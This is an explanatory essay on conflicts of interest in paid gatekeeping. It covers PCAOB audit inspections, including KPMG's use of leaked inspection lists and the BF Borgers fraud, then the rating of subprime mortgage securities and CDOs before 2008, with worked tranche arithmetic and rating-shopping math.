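Companies still pay their own auditors. Outside directors have less reason than a chief financial officer to want a lenient auditor, but they sit on the board of the company being audited and depend on its managers for much of what they know. Congress kept this payment arrangement and added an inspector to examine the audit firms. The inspector is funded by a compulsory fee on listed companies and securities brokers, so an audit firm cannot choose its inspector or threaten to take its business elsewhere.

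### How an inspection works

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* set out the main steps:

1. Inspectors choose which audits to review, and the firm has no say. They pick most of them because they look risky and some at random.
2. They read the auditors' working papers for parts of each audit, usually the hardest parts, and interview the people who did the work.
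3. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm. If they still suspect one after that, they send a written comment, which the firm may answer.
4. The PCAOB decides which deficiencies belong in the inspection report.

The firm also sees a draft of the report and has 30 days to dispute it with the board. It can then ask the SEC to review the final findings before the public sees them.

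Part I.A, the most closely watched part of the report, lists audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. Other sections cover lesser breaches of the standards and apparent breaches of the independence rules. The PCAOB publishes all of this but replaces the clients' names with labels such as "Issuer A". An investor can therefore learn that a firm had eight unsupported opinions, but not whether any of them concerned a company whose shares the investor owns.

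Part II criticises the firm's quality control, meaning how it trains, supervises and rewards its staff. By law these criticisms stay secret unless the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. In March 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published withheld passages from one earlier report because the firm had not fixed the problems in time.

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) shows how the selection of audits affects the results. Inspectors reviewed 64 audits. They chose 48 for risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics chose the other four. Inspectors found eight deficient audits, all among the 48 chosen for risk. KPMG's deficiency rate of 13% is therefore probably higher than the rate across all its audits, and the PCAOB warns that the sample is not representative.

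### Deficient audits and false accounts

An auditor who never checked a warehouse has no basis for vouching for the stock, though the stock may all be there. Inspectors usually cannot tell whether it is, because they see the auditor's papers and the company's public filings but not the company's own books.

The *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021), published by the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, covers the 366 audits that inspectors reviewed in 2019 at the firms they inspect every year. A quarter were deficient. In 3% of the 366, or about one for every eight deficient audits, the auditor's opinion on the accounts or the internal controls was known to be wrong. In 1%, the company had to restate its accounts. The true number of wrong opinions could be higher, because inspectors can see so little.

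Inspections are therefore best at catching auditors who failed to check. They are much worse at detecting forgeries that would have fooled a careful auditor, or doubts that an auditor never wrote down.

### Results for the largest firms

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with Part I.A deficiencies at the six largest firms. The PCAOB published the latest results, from its 2025 inspections, in August 2026.

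| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across every firm inspected, large and small, the PCAOB put the rate at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

The rates can change quickly. According to Compliance Week's *PCAOB 2021 inspection reports*, PwC's rate fell from 30% in 2019 to 1.9% in 2020 and was 3.6% in 2021. It had risen to 18% by 2023. The quality of a firm with thousands of auditors probably did not swing that much in four years. Each rate is based on around 60 audits, and inspectors change their focus from year to year.

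### Do inspections make audits better?

A falling deficiency rate may mean only that firms have learned to satisfy inspectors, so researchers have looked for effects on what auditors tell the public. They need uninspected auditors for comparison, but these are hard to find because the PCAOB is supposed to inspect every auditor of a company registered with the SEC. Phillip Lamoreaux found some in countries whose governments had kept the PCAOB out, as China did until 2022.

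Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors subject to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and more reports of serious weaknesses in their clients' controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of earnings management. These differences appeared whether or not the auditor's country had its own audit regulator. But countries that bar foreign inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect audits, so the comparison suggests but does not prove that access to inspect improves them.

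In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) tested whether an inspected firm changed its behaviour after a worse report, compared with other inspected firms over the same period. Firms with higher deficiency rates in their audits of internal controls went on to issue more adverse opinions on clients' controls, and audit fees rose. In their 2015 draft, they reported that the clients who received these opinions did have weak controls, which suggests that the auditors had not just become more cautious with everyone.

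Inspections may also improve audits that the PCAOB never examines. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' clients that had no American listing, across 55 countries. These clients' audits improved after the PCAOB first inspected their auditors, which suggests that the auditors had changed their general practices.

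Better audits do not obviously help a firm's business. DeFond and Lennox point out that higher fees and adverse opinions make a client more likely to dismiss its auditor, and that earlier research found little sign of American companies leaving a firm after a bad inspection report. The pressure to improve therefore seems to come much more from the regulator than from clients. This fits John Coffee's doubt about whether a reputation for toughness wins business.

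### KPMG's stolen lists

An inspection is a fair test only if the firm does not know which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG's leaders badly wanted to improve its poor inspection results, and the firm found out which audits would be inspected. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential inspection plans, and over the next two years someone still working at the PCAOB leaked more lists of planned inspections.

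At the time, auditors had 45 days after issuing a report to finish assembling their audit files. In 2016 KPMG partners used the lists to re-review audits that the PCAOB had selected while the files were still open, looking for gaps that inspectors might notice. The scheme ended in early 2017, after a KPMG partner received advance warning about an audit and reported the warning. KPMG dismissed the people involved and in June 2019 paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training exams.

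The PCAOB's pay system did nothing to prevent this. Its inspectors took no fees from KPMG, but they could hope for jobs there, and job offers, like audit fees, can compromise independence.

### BF Borgers

BF Borgers, a Colorado firm, audited hundreds of mostly small companies, including Donald Trump's media company. In May 2024 the SEC permanently banned the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, from SEC work, accusing the firm of a "massive fraud" that affected more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. According to the SEC, staff copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and Borgers accepted the ban and agreed to pay $14 million.

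This was a large-scale failure to check, and it happened at a firm the PCAOB supervised. Inspectors had already found serious deficiencies in the firm's audits, but companies kept hiring it. Like the butchers in Frank Partnoy's meat-inspection story, a small company that needs an auditor's signature to satisfy the law may gain little from a better audit.

### The fight over the PCAOB

Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, the SEC has been able to remove PCAOB members without giving a reason. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shadow SEC Statement No. 5* (2025), by Coffee and four other law professors, notes that the bill the Senate took up would also have forbidden the SEC to spend money on those duties. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget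 bill, and it was dropped.

The SEC then remade the PCAOB without Congress. Its chair, Erica Williams, who had pursued auditors aggressively, left in July 2025. In 2025, the PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits before Williams left and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). The SEC later replaced all but one board member. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY auditor, took office in February 2026.

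The PCAOB's budget has also shrunk. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) explains the cut to $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and calls it a first step in returning the PCAOB to its core mission. Under that budget, staff numbers would fall from 864 to 817 and the chair's salary by 52%, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*. In May the Financial Times reported that the PCAOB was considering deep cuts to its inspection staff, as quoted in Going Concern's *Friday Footnotes* (2026). In November the board approved $350 million for 2027, Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. If the SEC approves it too, the budget will be about 12% below its 2025 level.

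The board has also been loosening its rules. It has proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that in August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

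Christina Ho, a PCAOB board member until January 2026, argues in the Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* that the board should be abolished. Its budget grew by 40% between 2022 and 2025, until it exceeded that of the agency regulating the American derivatives market. About 27% of enforcement orders from January 2022 to March 2025 concerned minor infractions such as late forms. Ho argues that deficiency rates rose while restatements became rarer because inspectors fault auditors for missing paperwork even when they reached the right answer. She wants Congress to fold the PCAOB into the SEC within three years or, failing that, inspectors to concentrate on firms' quality control and review fewer individual audits.

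The 2019 figures give some support to the complaint about paperwork, since most deficiencies led to no known error. The comparison with restatements is weaker, because restatements cover only errors that have been discovered, and the Big Four's deficiency rates have since fallen steeply. A merger also assumes that the SEC has the capacity to do the work.

The five professors credit the PCAOB with a large fall in serious deficiencies and argue that Congress should at least hold hearings before abolishing it. One of them told a House committee that before 2002 auditors answered mainly to "largely toothless, self-regulatory bodies". Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) records that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the board to strengthen its inspections.

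Logothetis has already adopted part of Christina Ho's proposed reforms. Soyoung Ho (2026), in *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*, reports that inspections will focus more on quality control. This could be a sensible use of inspectors' time, since one bad quality control system can spoil many audits. But the law keeps criticisms of quality control secret for at least a year, so the public would probably learn less about what inspectors find.

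### Can the 2025 results be trusted?

The record results in the table came out under the new board. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, doubts them in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%, depending on the starting year, but it was 8%. Kramer estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance alone would produce such a drop from 2024. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the estimate doesn't show whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient.

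Kramer also points to the reports' dates. All four had the same date in 2025, but in 2026 KPMG's and Deloitte's were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but admits this is speculation about a secret process. EY showed the biggest improvement, and the new chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work there. Kramer could not establish whether they recused themselves from decisions about the firm.

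However, George Botic, acting chair in 2025, said before the new board arrived that he was certain the rates would fall again (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, 2025). According to a news report that Elam (2025) reposted in December 2025, EY expected a rate of 9% or less. If that is right, most of EY's fall from 28% happened before Logothetis took office, and later intervention could explain only the last few percentage points. EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

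Inspectors could still have become more lenient earlier, after Williams left. The draft reports would help settle whether they did, but the law keeps them from the public. Audit firms can still show them to their clients' audit committees, and Kramer suggests that the committees ask for them.

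## Credit ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

Credit rating agencies had no equivalent of the PCAOB during the American housing boom. Congress gave the SEC more power over them in September 2006, but the law took effect only in June 2007 and barred the SEC from regulating the content of the agencies' rating models. Between 2004 and 2008, Moody's and S&P rated tens of thousands of securities backed by home loans, many of which were subprime, meaning they were made to people with poor credit records.

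By early 2010, the rating agencies had downgraded 93% of the AAA (top-rated) subprime securities issued in 2006, and 91% of those issued in 2007, to "junk", meaning below investment grade (Levin, 2010, *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*). Levin chaired the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which investigated the agencies. Much of the evidence about how they worked comes from the subcommittee's hearing record, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), which includes many of the agencies' internal e-mails.

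### How pooling turns risky loans into safe securities

A bank can sell home loans to investors by pooling thousands of loans and selling claims on the repayments. These claims, called tranches, take losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche loses money first. The senior tranche loses money only after the tranches below it have lost everything, so it can be much safer than the average loan in the pool.

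Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, use two bonds to show how a tranche's risk depends on whether defaults are correlated. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and sells two tranches of $1 each. The junior tranche pays only if both bonds pay, and the senior tranche pays unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10) and the junior tranche fails 19% of the time (1 − 0.90 × 0.90). If the two bonds always default together, each tranche fails 10% of the time, the same as each bond on its own.

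Pooling changes who bears the risk but does not remove any of it. In both cases, the two tranches' chances of failure add up to 20%, the same as for the two bonds. How the risk is split between the tranches depends on how often the bonds default together.

Larger pools produce a larger share of safe securities. With three independent bonds, the three tranches fail 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1% of the time, so two-thirds of the money is in tranches safer than any of the bonds. Fitch reported in 2007 that about 60% of the world's structured products (securities built by pooling and slicing) had AAA ratings, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues.

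To rate a tranche of a mortgage security, an agency has to estimate the chance that many of the underlying loans will default at the same time, whereas it can ignore the chance of simultaneous defaults by other companies when rating a single company. Home loans made in the same region and year are likely to go bad together if house prices fall.

### Re-pooling and small errors

Investors readily bought AAA tranches, but the lower ones were hard to sell. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, described how the collateralised debt obligation (CDO) created new demand for them. A CDO pools lower tranches from many mortgage securities and divides the pool into new tranches. By Moody's figures, securities built from other structured securities grew from 2.6% of the CDO market in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

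In the two-bond example, a bank could pool junior tranches from two separate pools, where each tranche has a 19% chance of failing. The new senior tranche fails only if both junior tranches fail, which happens 3.6% of the time (0.19 × 0.19). The bank has turned the riskiest parts of two pools into a security that looks almost three times as safe as the original bonds.

The table shows how often each security fails if the bonds are slightly riskier than the bank assumed or if they all default together.

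| Security | Independent, 10% default rate | Independent, 12% default rate | All default together, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bond | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| First senior tranche | 1% | 1.4% | 10% |
| First junior tranche | 19% | 22.6% | 10% |
| CDO's senior tranche | 3.6% | 5.1% | 10% |

Raising the bonds' default rate by a fifth makes both senior tranches about two-fifths more likely to fail. Wrongly assuming that defaults are independent causes a much larger error. With only two bonds in each pool, the second round of slicing magnifies an error in the default rate about as much as the first, but in realistic pools it can magnify it much more.

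Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and defaults within a pool were moderately correlated. In each pool, a junior tranche absorbed the first 6% of losses, a middle tranche absorbed the next 6%, and a senior tranche absorbed the rest. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches into a CDO and sliced it the same way. This table gives the grades the tranches would deserve at different default rates, without pluses and minuses.

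| Tranche | 5% default rate | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool, middle | BBB | B | CCC | CC |
| Original pool, senior | AAA | AAA | A | BBB |
| CDO, middle | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale |
| CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

If an agency had assumed a default rate of 5% and the true rate were 7.5%, its ratings of the individual bonds would have been wrong by only a notch or two, but the CDO's middle tranche would have fallen from AAA to BBB. At a true rate of 10%, the tranche would have lost half of its expected payoff.

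CDOs are fragile because the tranches inside them are thin. A middle tranche loses nothing until its pool has lost 6%, and by 12% it has lost everything. If the same fall in house prices pushes losses in every pool past 12%, all the middle tranches are wiped out and the CDO has nothing left to pay even its senior investors. The simulation understated this risk because it assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated.

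An index of 20 subprime securities rated BBB fell from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) were made of securities like these. In 2007, Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of CDOs backed by mortgages and other loans, and a year later 27 of them were rated junk.

### How a rating was made and bought

The agencies used much the same process for mortgage securities and CDOs:

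1. The investment bank arranging the deal sent the agency data about the loans, such as borrowers' credit scores and the size of each loan relative to the value of the house. If a CDO was still buying assets, the bank might send a list of intended purchases and supply the real list a day or two before the deal closed.
2. An analyst put the data into the agency's model, which compared the loans with past mortgages and estimated how much the pool would lose.
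3. From that estimate, the model calculated how large a cushion of junior claims the AAA tranche needed beneath it.
4. The analyst and the bank discussed the deal, and often negotiated over how its features would affect the grades.
5. A committee of analysts and managers voted on the analyst's recommendation. The agency then gave the grades to the bank and published them.

The rating process usually took two to six weeks. Analysts mostly relied on the model to judge credit risk and spent their time on the deal's legal structure. The agencies also distributed their CDO software, and anyone could download Fitch's model as a spreadsheet. A bank could therefore test a deal before submitting it and adjust the tranches until they barely passed.

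The agencies had charged issuers since 1970, as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted in its final report. At the height of the boom, a rating for a mortgage security or CDO cost between $50,000 and more than $1 million, plus $35,000 to $50,000 for monitoring. SEC staff reported in 2008 that an agency typically received its fee only if it issued the rating, although some banks paid a smaller fee for abandoned work. An agency that demanded a larger cushion against losses than its rivals did could therefore lose the deal and earn little or nothing for weeks of work.

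The business grew quickly. S&P rated about 700 mortgage deals and 80 CDOs in 2002, and more than 1,600 mortgage deals and 340 CDOs in 2006. Its revenue from structured finance rose from $184 million in 2002 to $561 million in 2007. At Moody's, structured finance brought in 44% of revenue in 2006, compared with 32% from corporate bonds.

The reputation argument is weaker here because a few large investment banks arranged most of these deals and returned with new ones every month. If a dishonest agency has a 5% chance of being exposed, honesty is more profitable only if exposure would drive away more than 20 equally valuable clients. An agency that got its mortgage business in equal shares from 12 banks could not lose that many, so only the damage to its other business, such as rating companies, could make honesty more profitable.

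The agencies also had little to fear from investors' lawsuits. Pursuit Partners, a hedge fund, sued the Swiss bank UBS, Moody's and S&P over a CDO that collapsed within months. The two agencies were dropped from the case, and Levin explained that the law at the time did not allow private lawsuits against them even for reckless ratings.

### The arithmetic of rating shopping

Rating shopping means asking several agencies for a rating and publishing only the most favourable one. It can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest.

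Suppose three agencies each estimate the quality of a security. Each estimate is the true quality plus an error, and the errors are independent, follow the usual bell curve, average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. Each agency is therefore right on average. But the highest of the three estimates exceeds the true quality by an average of

3σ / (2√π) ≈ 0.85σ

With two agencies, the more favorable opinion overshoots by about 0.56σ on average. If a careful analyst with perfect information would rate 75% of a pool AAA, and σ is 4 percentage points, the AAA share in the most favorable of three honest opinions will average 78.4%. In a $1 billion deal, that is $34 million of securities wrongly rated AAA.

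In this situation, an agency could truthfully defend its record by saying that its estimates were unbiased across all the deals it examined. But investors saw only the deals it won, where it was most likely to have been too generous. They could have allowed for this if they had known how many agencies the bank had asked and what the others had concluded, but that information was normally private.

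A bank gains from shopping for ratings only when the agencies disagree. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average overstatement falls to 0.85σ × √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 makes it half as large as it would be with uncorrelated errors. The theory that shopping inflated the ratings therefore competes to some extent with the theory that all the agencies made the same mistake about house prices.

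Publishing two ratings also limits the problem. If a bank gets three estimates and drops the lowest, investors who rely on the lower of the remaining two are using the middle estimate, which is right on average. Many CDO tranches had ratings from both Moody's and S&P, and investors paid more for these tranches than for those with one rating.

The evidence on ratings shopping is mixed. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches of CDOs backed by mortgages and other loans were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008 if only one agency had rated them, especially if that agency was S&P. Shopping would produce this pattern, since a bank that can find only one favourable opinion will publish only one.

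But *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, by John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Tang, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. Rating shopping alone would predict the opposite. The two studies measure different outcomes, so both results can be correct.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang proposed that the agencies were "catering", or loosening their own judgements to keep up with each other. The two agencies often disagreed about how likely defaults were to occur together, and even about the quality of the assets, yet they typically gave AAA to exactly the same share of a deal. When a rival's assumptions were more lenient, an agency tended to give AAA to a larger share than its own model supported. If this is right, a second rating gave investors little protection, because the second agency had adjusted its rating to match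 the first.

### Market share and unused models

The agencies' e-mails show that staff worried about losing business to lenient rivals. In May 2004 an S&P employee reported losing a "huge" mortgage deal to Moody's because S&P had required a much larger cushion, and wrote that the company needed to "address this now" for future deals. In March 2005 another wrote that S&P could have released a new version of its mortgage model months earlier if staff had not needed to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". (Alt-A loans fall between prime and subprime, and often lack full proof of income.)

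Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, later told staff that Fitch and S&P "went nuts" in 2004 and 2005 and that "everything was investment grade". McDaniel had an interest in blaming competitors. But in October 2007 Moody's chief risk officer warned him that bankers' arguments and the company's focus on market share put the quality of Moody's own ratings at risk.

The agencies' handling of their improved models is stronger evidence than their e-mails, which can show a motive without showing that any rating changed. In July 2006 S&P updated its mortgage model and concluded that subprime securities needed 40% more protection against losses. It applied the new model to new deals but did not retest the securities it had already rated, even though many contained the same kinds of loans. Moody's also did not retest its old ratings after strengthening its model. S&P revised its CDO model in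 the summer of 2005 but held it back for more than a year while staff discussed how to justify not applying it to existing CDOs.

Retesting existing securities with the new model would have forced the agencies to downgrade securities they had recently been paid to rate. The agencies had legitimate reasons for caution, since a change of model gives no new information about borrowers and sudden downgrades can force investors to sell. But an agency that believed new subprime deals needed 40% more protection had good reason to doubt its ratings of similar older deals, and the agencies failed to tell investors about that doubt.

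The agencies also failed to investigate signs of trouble in the underlying loans. Their models made no allowance for the growth of mortgage fraud, although the FBI had warned about it in 2004 and staff discussed it. In August 2006 an S&P employee wrote of "rampant appraisal and underwriting fraud". The next month, another reported severe losses on individual loans and wanted to publish the data, but thought it might be "too much of a powder keg". In January 2007 an S&P analyst asked whether a Goldman Sachs deal needed special treatment because its loans came from Fremont, a lender with unusually high delinquency rates. One supervisor replied that S&P did not treat Fremont's loans any differently, and another approved the deal once the analyst confirmed that the credit scores were current. S&P and Moody's both gave AAA ratings to parts of the deal and began downgrading it within the year.

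Overwork made careful checking less likely. A Moody's analyst worried in May 2006 that the agency could not give complicated deals "the attention they really deserve". In February 2007 a member of the S&P group that monitored existing mortgage ratings wrote, "We do not have the resources to support what we are doing now." The agencies' operating margins averaged 53% between 2000 and 2007, so they could have afforded more staff.

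The subcommittee picked its exhibits from millions of pages, and a search that large will turn up some embarrassing messages. One exhibit seemed to show Merrill Lynch agreeing to a higher fee in return for better ratings. The day before the hearing, the subcommittee learned of a longer version of the exchange, in which Moody's had told the bank that its analysis was independent of the fee. Levin acknowledged this at the hearing. In some other e-mails, staff resisted pressure. One from June 2005 called changing the criteria to win a deal "a bad idea". In July 2007 an S&P employee predicted that if the company suffered "an Arthur Andersen event", the cause would be arrogance, not greed or a lack of ethics.

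The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Four commissioners dissented from the majority's report. In July 2007, S&P downgraded 612 subprime securities and Moody's downgraded 399, within days of each other. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded more than 8,000 mortgage securities and CDOs. In April 2011, the Senate subcommittee's staff called the mass downgrades of July 2007 the immediate trigger of the crisis, according to Banker & Tradesman.

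### Ratings more generous than the model

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) tested whether one of the top rating agencies followed its own analysis when it rated 916 CDOs. For each CDO, the paper compared the share that the agency's model would have allowed to be AAA with the share that the agency rated AAA.

The rating agency frequently allowed collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) a larger AAA share than its model supported, and these adjustments grew over time. They were largest for the CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model. Factors that might have justified the adjustments explained little of this pattern, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments were later downgraded most severely.

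Rating committees are supposed to use judgement, but their departures from the model don't seem to have captured real strengths that it left out, such as a skilled manager or an unusual legal protection. If they had, the CDOs that received these adjustments should have performed about as well as others with the same grade, but they did worse. In an earlier draft of the paper, the model's direct output predicted performance more accurately than the agency's ratings did, so the committees seem to have made the ratings less accurate.

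The study can't show why the committees made the adjustments. They may have wanted to please the banks, or they may have come to expect every CDO to have about the same AAA share and distrusted the model when it gave a lower one. Both explanations are consistent with larger adjustments for weaker deals. In either case, the agency had the information it needed to recognize the weaker deals, because its own software had identified them before the committee voted.

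### Did everyone make the same mistake?

The agencies' main defence was that almost everyone else had also been wrong about house prices. Their mortgage data covered a period in which American house prices had never fallen so far nationwide, and both the fall and the financial crisis surprised most investors. The agencies also had little history on subprime loans. Lenders made about $97 billion of them in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006, so most had never been through a recession.

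The agencies were partly open about their assumption that house prices would keep rising. In March 2007 the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch on a conference call what drove its subprime model. Fitch's staff said the drivers were borrowers' credit scores and house prices that rose by a low or middling single-digit percentage every year, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would "break down completely" if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for an extended period, and that the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. Fitch's answer was candid, but it also shows that nobody had built the model to handle a sustained fall in house prices, which was the most obvious danger.

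Other experts shared the agencies' confidence. Bank regulators let banks hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones, whether they were corporate bonds or were built from subprime loans. In 2005 a committee of central bankers concluded that the agencies' conflict of interest was probably no worse in structured finance than in ordinary bond ratings. Investment banks still held hundreds of billions of dollars of risky assets when the market collapsed, which suggests that many bankers believed in what they were selling, although some of those assets were deals they had not yet sold.

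The best evidence for the defence comes from the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, who measured how much investors in mortgage securities eventually lost. *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018), a blog post on their study, reports that by December 2013 AAA subprime securities had lost an average of 0.42% of their principal, compared with 2.2% for AAA securities backed by prime loans, which are made to borrowers with good credit.

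The loss figures suggest that most of the money in AAA subprime securities was repaid, although many of the securities were riskier than their grade implied. More than 90% of AAA subprime securities from 2006 and 2007 were later downgraded to junk, but a downgrade is a forecast, and even a security that defaults can pay back 99% of its principal. The loss figures also differ from the downgrade figure because they give more weight to larger securities and include securities from earlier, safer years.

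The agencies' mistakes on ordinary AAA mortgage securities were real but much less extreme than the downgrades suggest. The subcommittee put the historical expected loss at less than 0.05% for AAA investments and about 1% for BBB. By that measure, AAA subprime securities lost more than eight times the expected amount, and AAA prime securities did worse than a typical BBB investment. However, those norms are averages over good and bad years, and any security will look worse if it is judged only on its performance in the worst housing crash in decades.

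Ospina and Uhlig studied mortgage securities, not the CDOs built from their lower tranches, so their result does not show that the CDO ratings were sound. The simulation by Coval and colleagues predicts that these CDOs would be more sensitive to errors. The senior tranche of an ordinary pool kept most of its value under large errors, while a CDO made from middle tranches could lose its AAA grade after a small one.

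A shared mistake about house prices also cannot explain everything the agencies did. It would have inflated the model's output for almost every deal, but it would not have led committees to exceed that output, or to exceed it most for the weakest deals. It also does not explain why S&P failed to retest old securities after its own staff had concluded that the risk was higher.

A conflict of interest can also let an honest error last for years. The agencies had little financial reason to discover their mistake, since a better model would have cost money to build and could have driven away clients by requiring larger cushions against losses. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings from 1995 to 2005, told the subcommittee that the company's model had needed updating but that S&P would not commit the resources. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (Raiter, 2010) puts a lack of SEC oversight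 first among the reasons for the agencies' failure.

The ratings therefore most likely failed because of both a mistake about house prices and competition for fees. The mistake accounts for much of the damage to ordinary mortgage securities, and re-pooling made it disastrous for CDOs. Competition made the ratings more generous than the agencies' own analysis supported, and it delayed the corrections.

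### The settlements

In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits by the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit breaking the law, but it acknowledged in an agreed statement of facts that concern for its business had affected decisions about its rating models. In January 2017 Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million to the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia. It acknowledged that it had rated some securities by more lenient standards than its published ones.

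Companies often settle cases they might have won, so the payments alone prove little. The acknowledgements are more informative because S&P had told the public its ratings were independent of its business interests.

The S&P payment also gives a rough idea of whether the penalty was large enough to deter. If the company's structured finance revenue rose steadily from $184 million in 2002 to $561 million in 2007, it totalled about $2.2 billion. At a 53% operating margin, the profit would be about $1.2 billion, a little less than the settlement. Even if all of that profit had depended on lowering its standards, a company certain of being caught would have gained almost nothing by doing so. But a company that expected a 50% chance of being caught, and to pay years later, would have expected a large profit. This estimate leaves out legal costs, other lawsuits and lost business. Coval and colleagues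 report that the agencies' share prices fell by about half when the market for structured products collapsed.

### Why corporate bond ratings held up better

Companies also pay for their own ratings, and the agencies had rated corporate bonds this way for more than 30 years without a comparable disaster. Their record was far from perfect. For example, Enron still had an investment-grade rating four days before it filed for bankruptcy, but that error did not spread to thousands of other ratings.

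Part of the difference is bargaining power. Thousands of companies issue bonds, most of them only occasionally, so an agency can offend almost any one of them without losing much business. A journalist summed up corporate treasurers' view of the agencies in 1995: "You can't control them, and you can't escape them." Moody's and S&P also had a policy of rating almost every corporate bond sold to the American public, whether or not the company asked. A company that disliked its rating could refuse to pay but could not easily get rid of the rating. Banks selling mortgage securities, by contrast, could go to another agency before a strict one published anything.

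A bank designing a CDO could change the assets or the size of the tranches until the agency's model gave AAA to as much of the deal as possible. A company has less room to do this because its business exists before anyone rates it. It can cut its debts to earn a better grade, but it cannot rearrange its factories and customers every few weeks to fit the model. If a model underestimates some kind of risk, banks that design deals around it will tend to fill them with that risk, even if nobody at the agency is trying to help them.

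Outsiders can also check a corporate rating more easily than a CDO rating. Investors can read a listed company's audited accounts and watch its share price, so they may notice when its rating looks too high. Few investors had the data or software to examine the thousands of mortgages behind a CDO's hundred or so securities. The chance of exposure in the reputation inequality is therefore lower for a CDO, at least until many CDOs fail at once.

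The remaining differences from corporate bonds would have made mortgage securities harder to rate even if investors had paid the agencies. The agencies had decades of data on corporate defaults, including defaults in recessions. Misjudging one company did not affect investors in other companies' bonds, but a wrong assumption about house prices affected every mortgage deal. Senior tranches were also designed to withstand all but a severe downturn, so they could look sound for years and then fail together.

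This makes it hard to say how much of the damage the issuer-pays model caused. Issuers paid for ratings in both markets, so the model cannot explain the difference by itself. It may have done much more harm in the mortgage market, where a few clients controlled the business, could shop for ratings in private and could design their products around the rating criteria. But mortgage securities were also much harder to rate, and comparing the two markets cannot show how much of the difference was due to that.

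## Rating agencies since 2008: new rules and other payers

The history of corporate bond ratings is a better test of how much the payer matters than a comparison with mortgage securities. S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers, and later faced new rivals that were paid in different ways.

### S&P's switch to issuer fees in 1974

Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, a business that depended on stopping subscribers from sharing them. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites an observation that the switch to charging issuers in the early 1970s coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P followed in July 1974.

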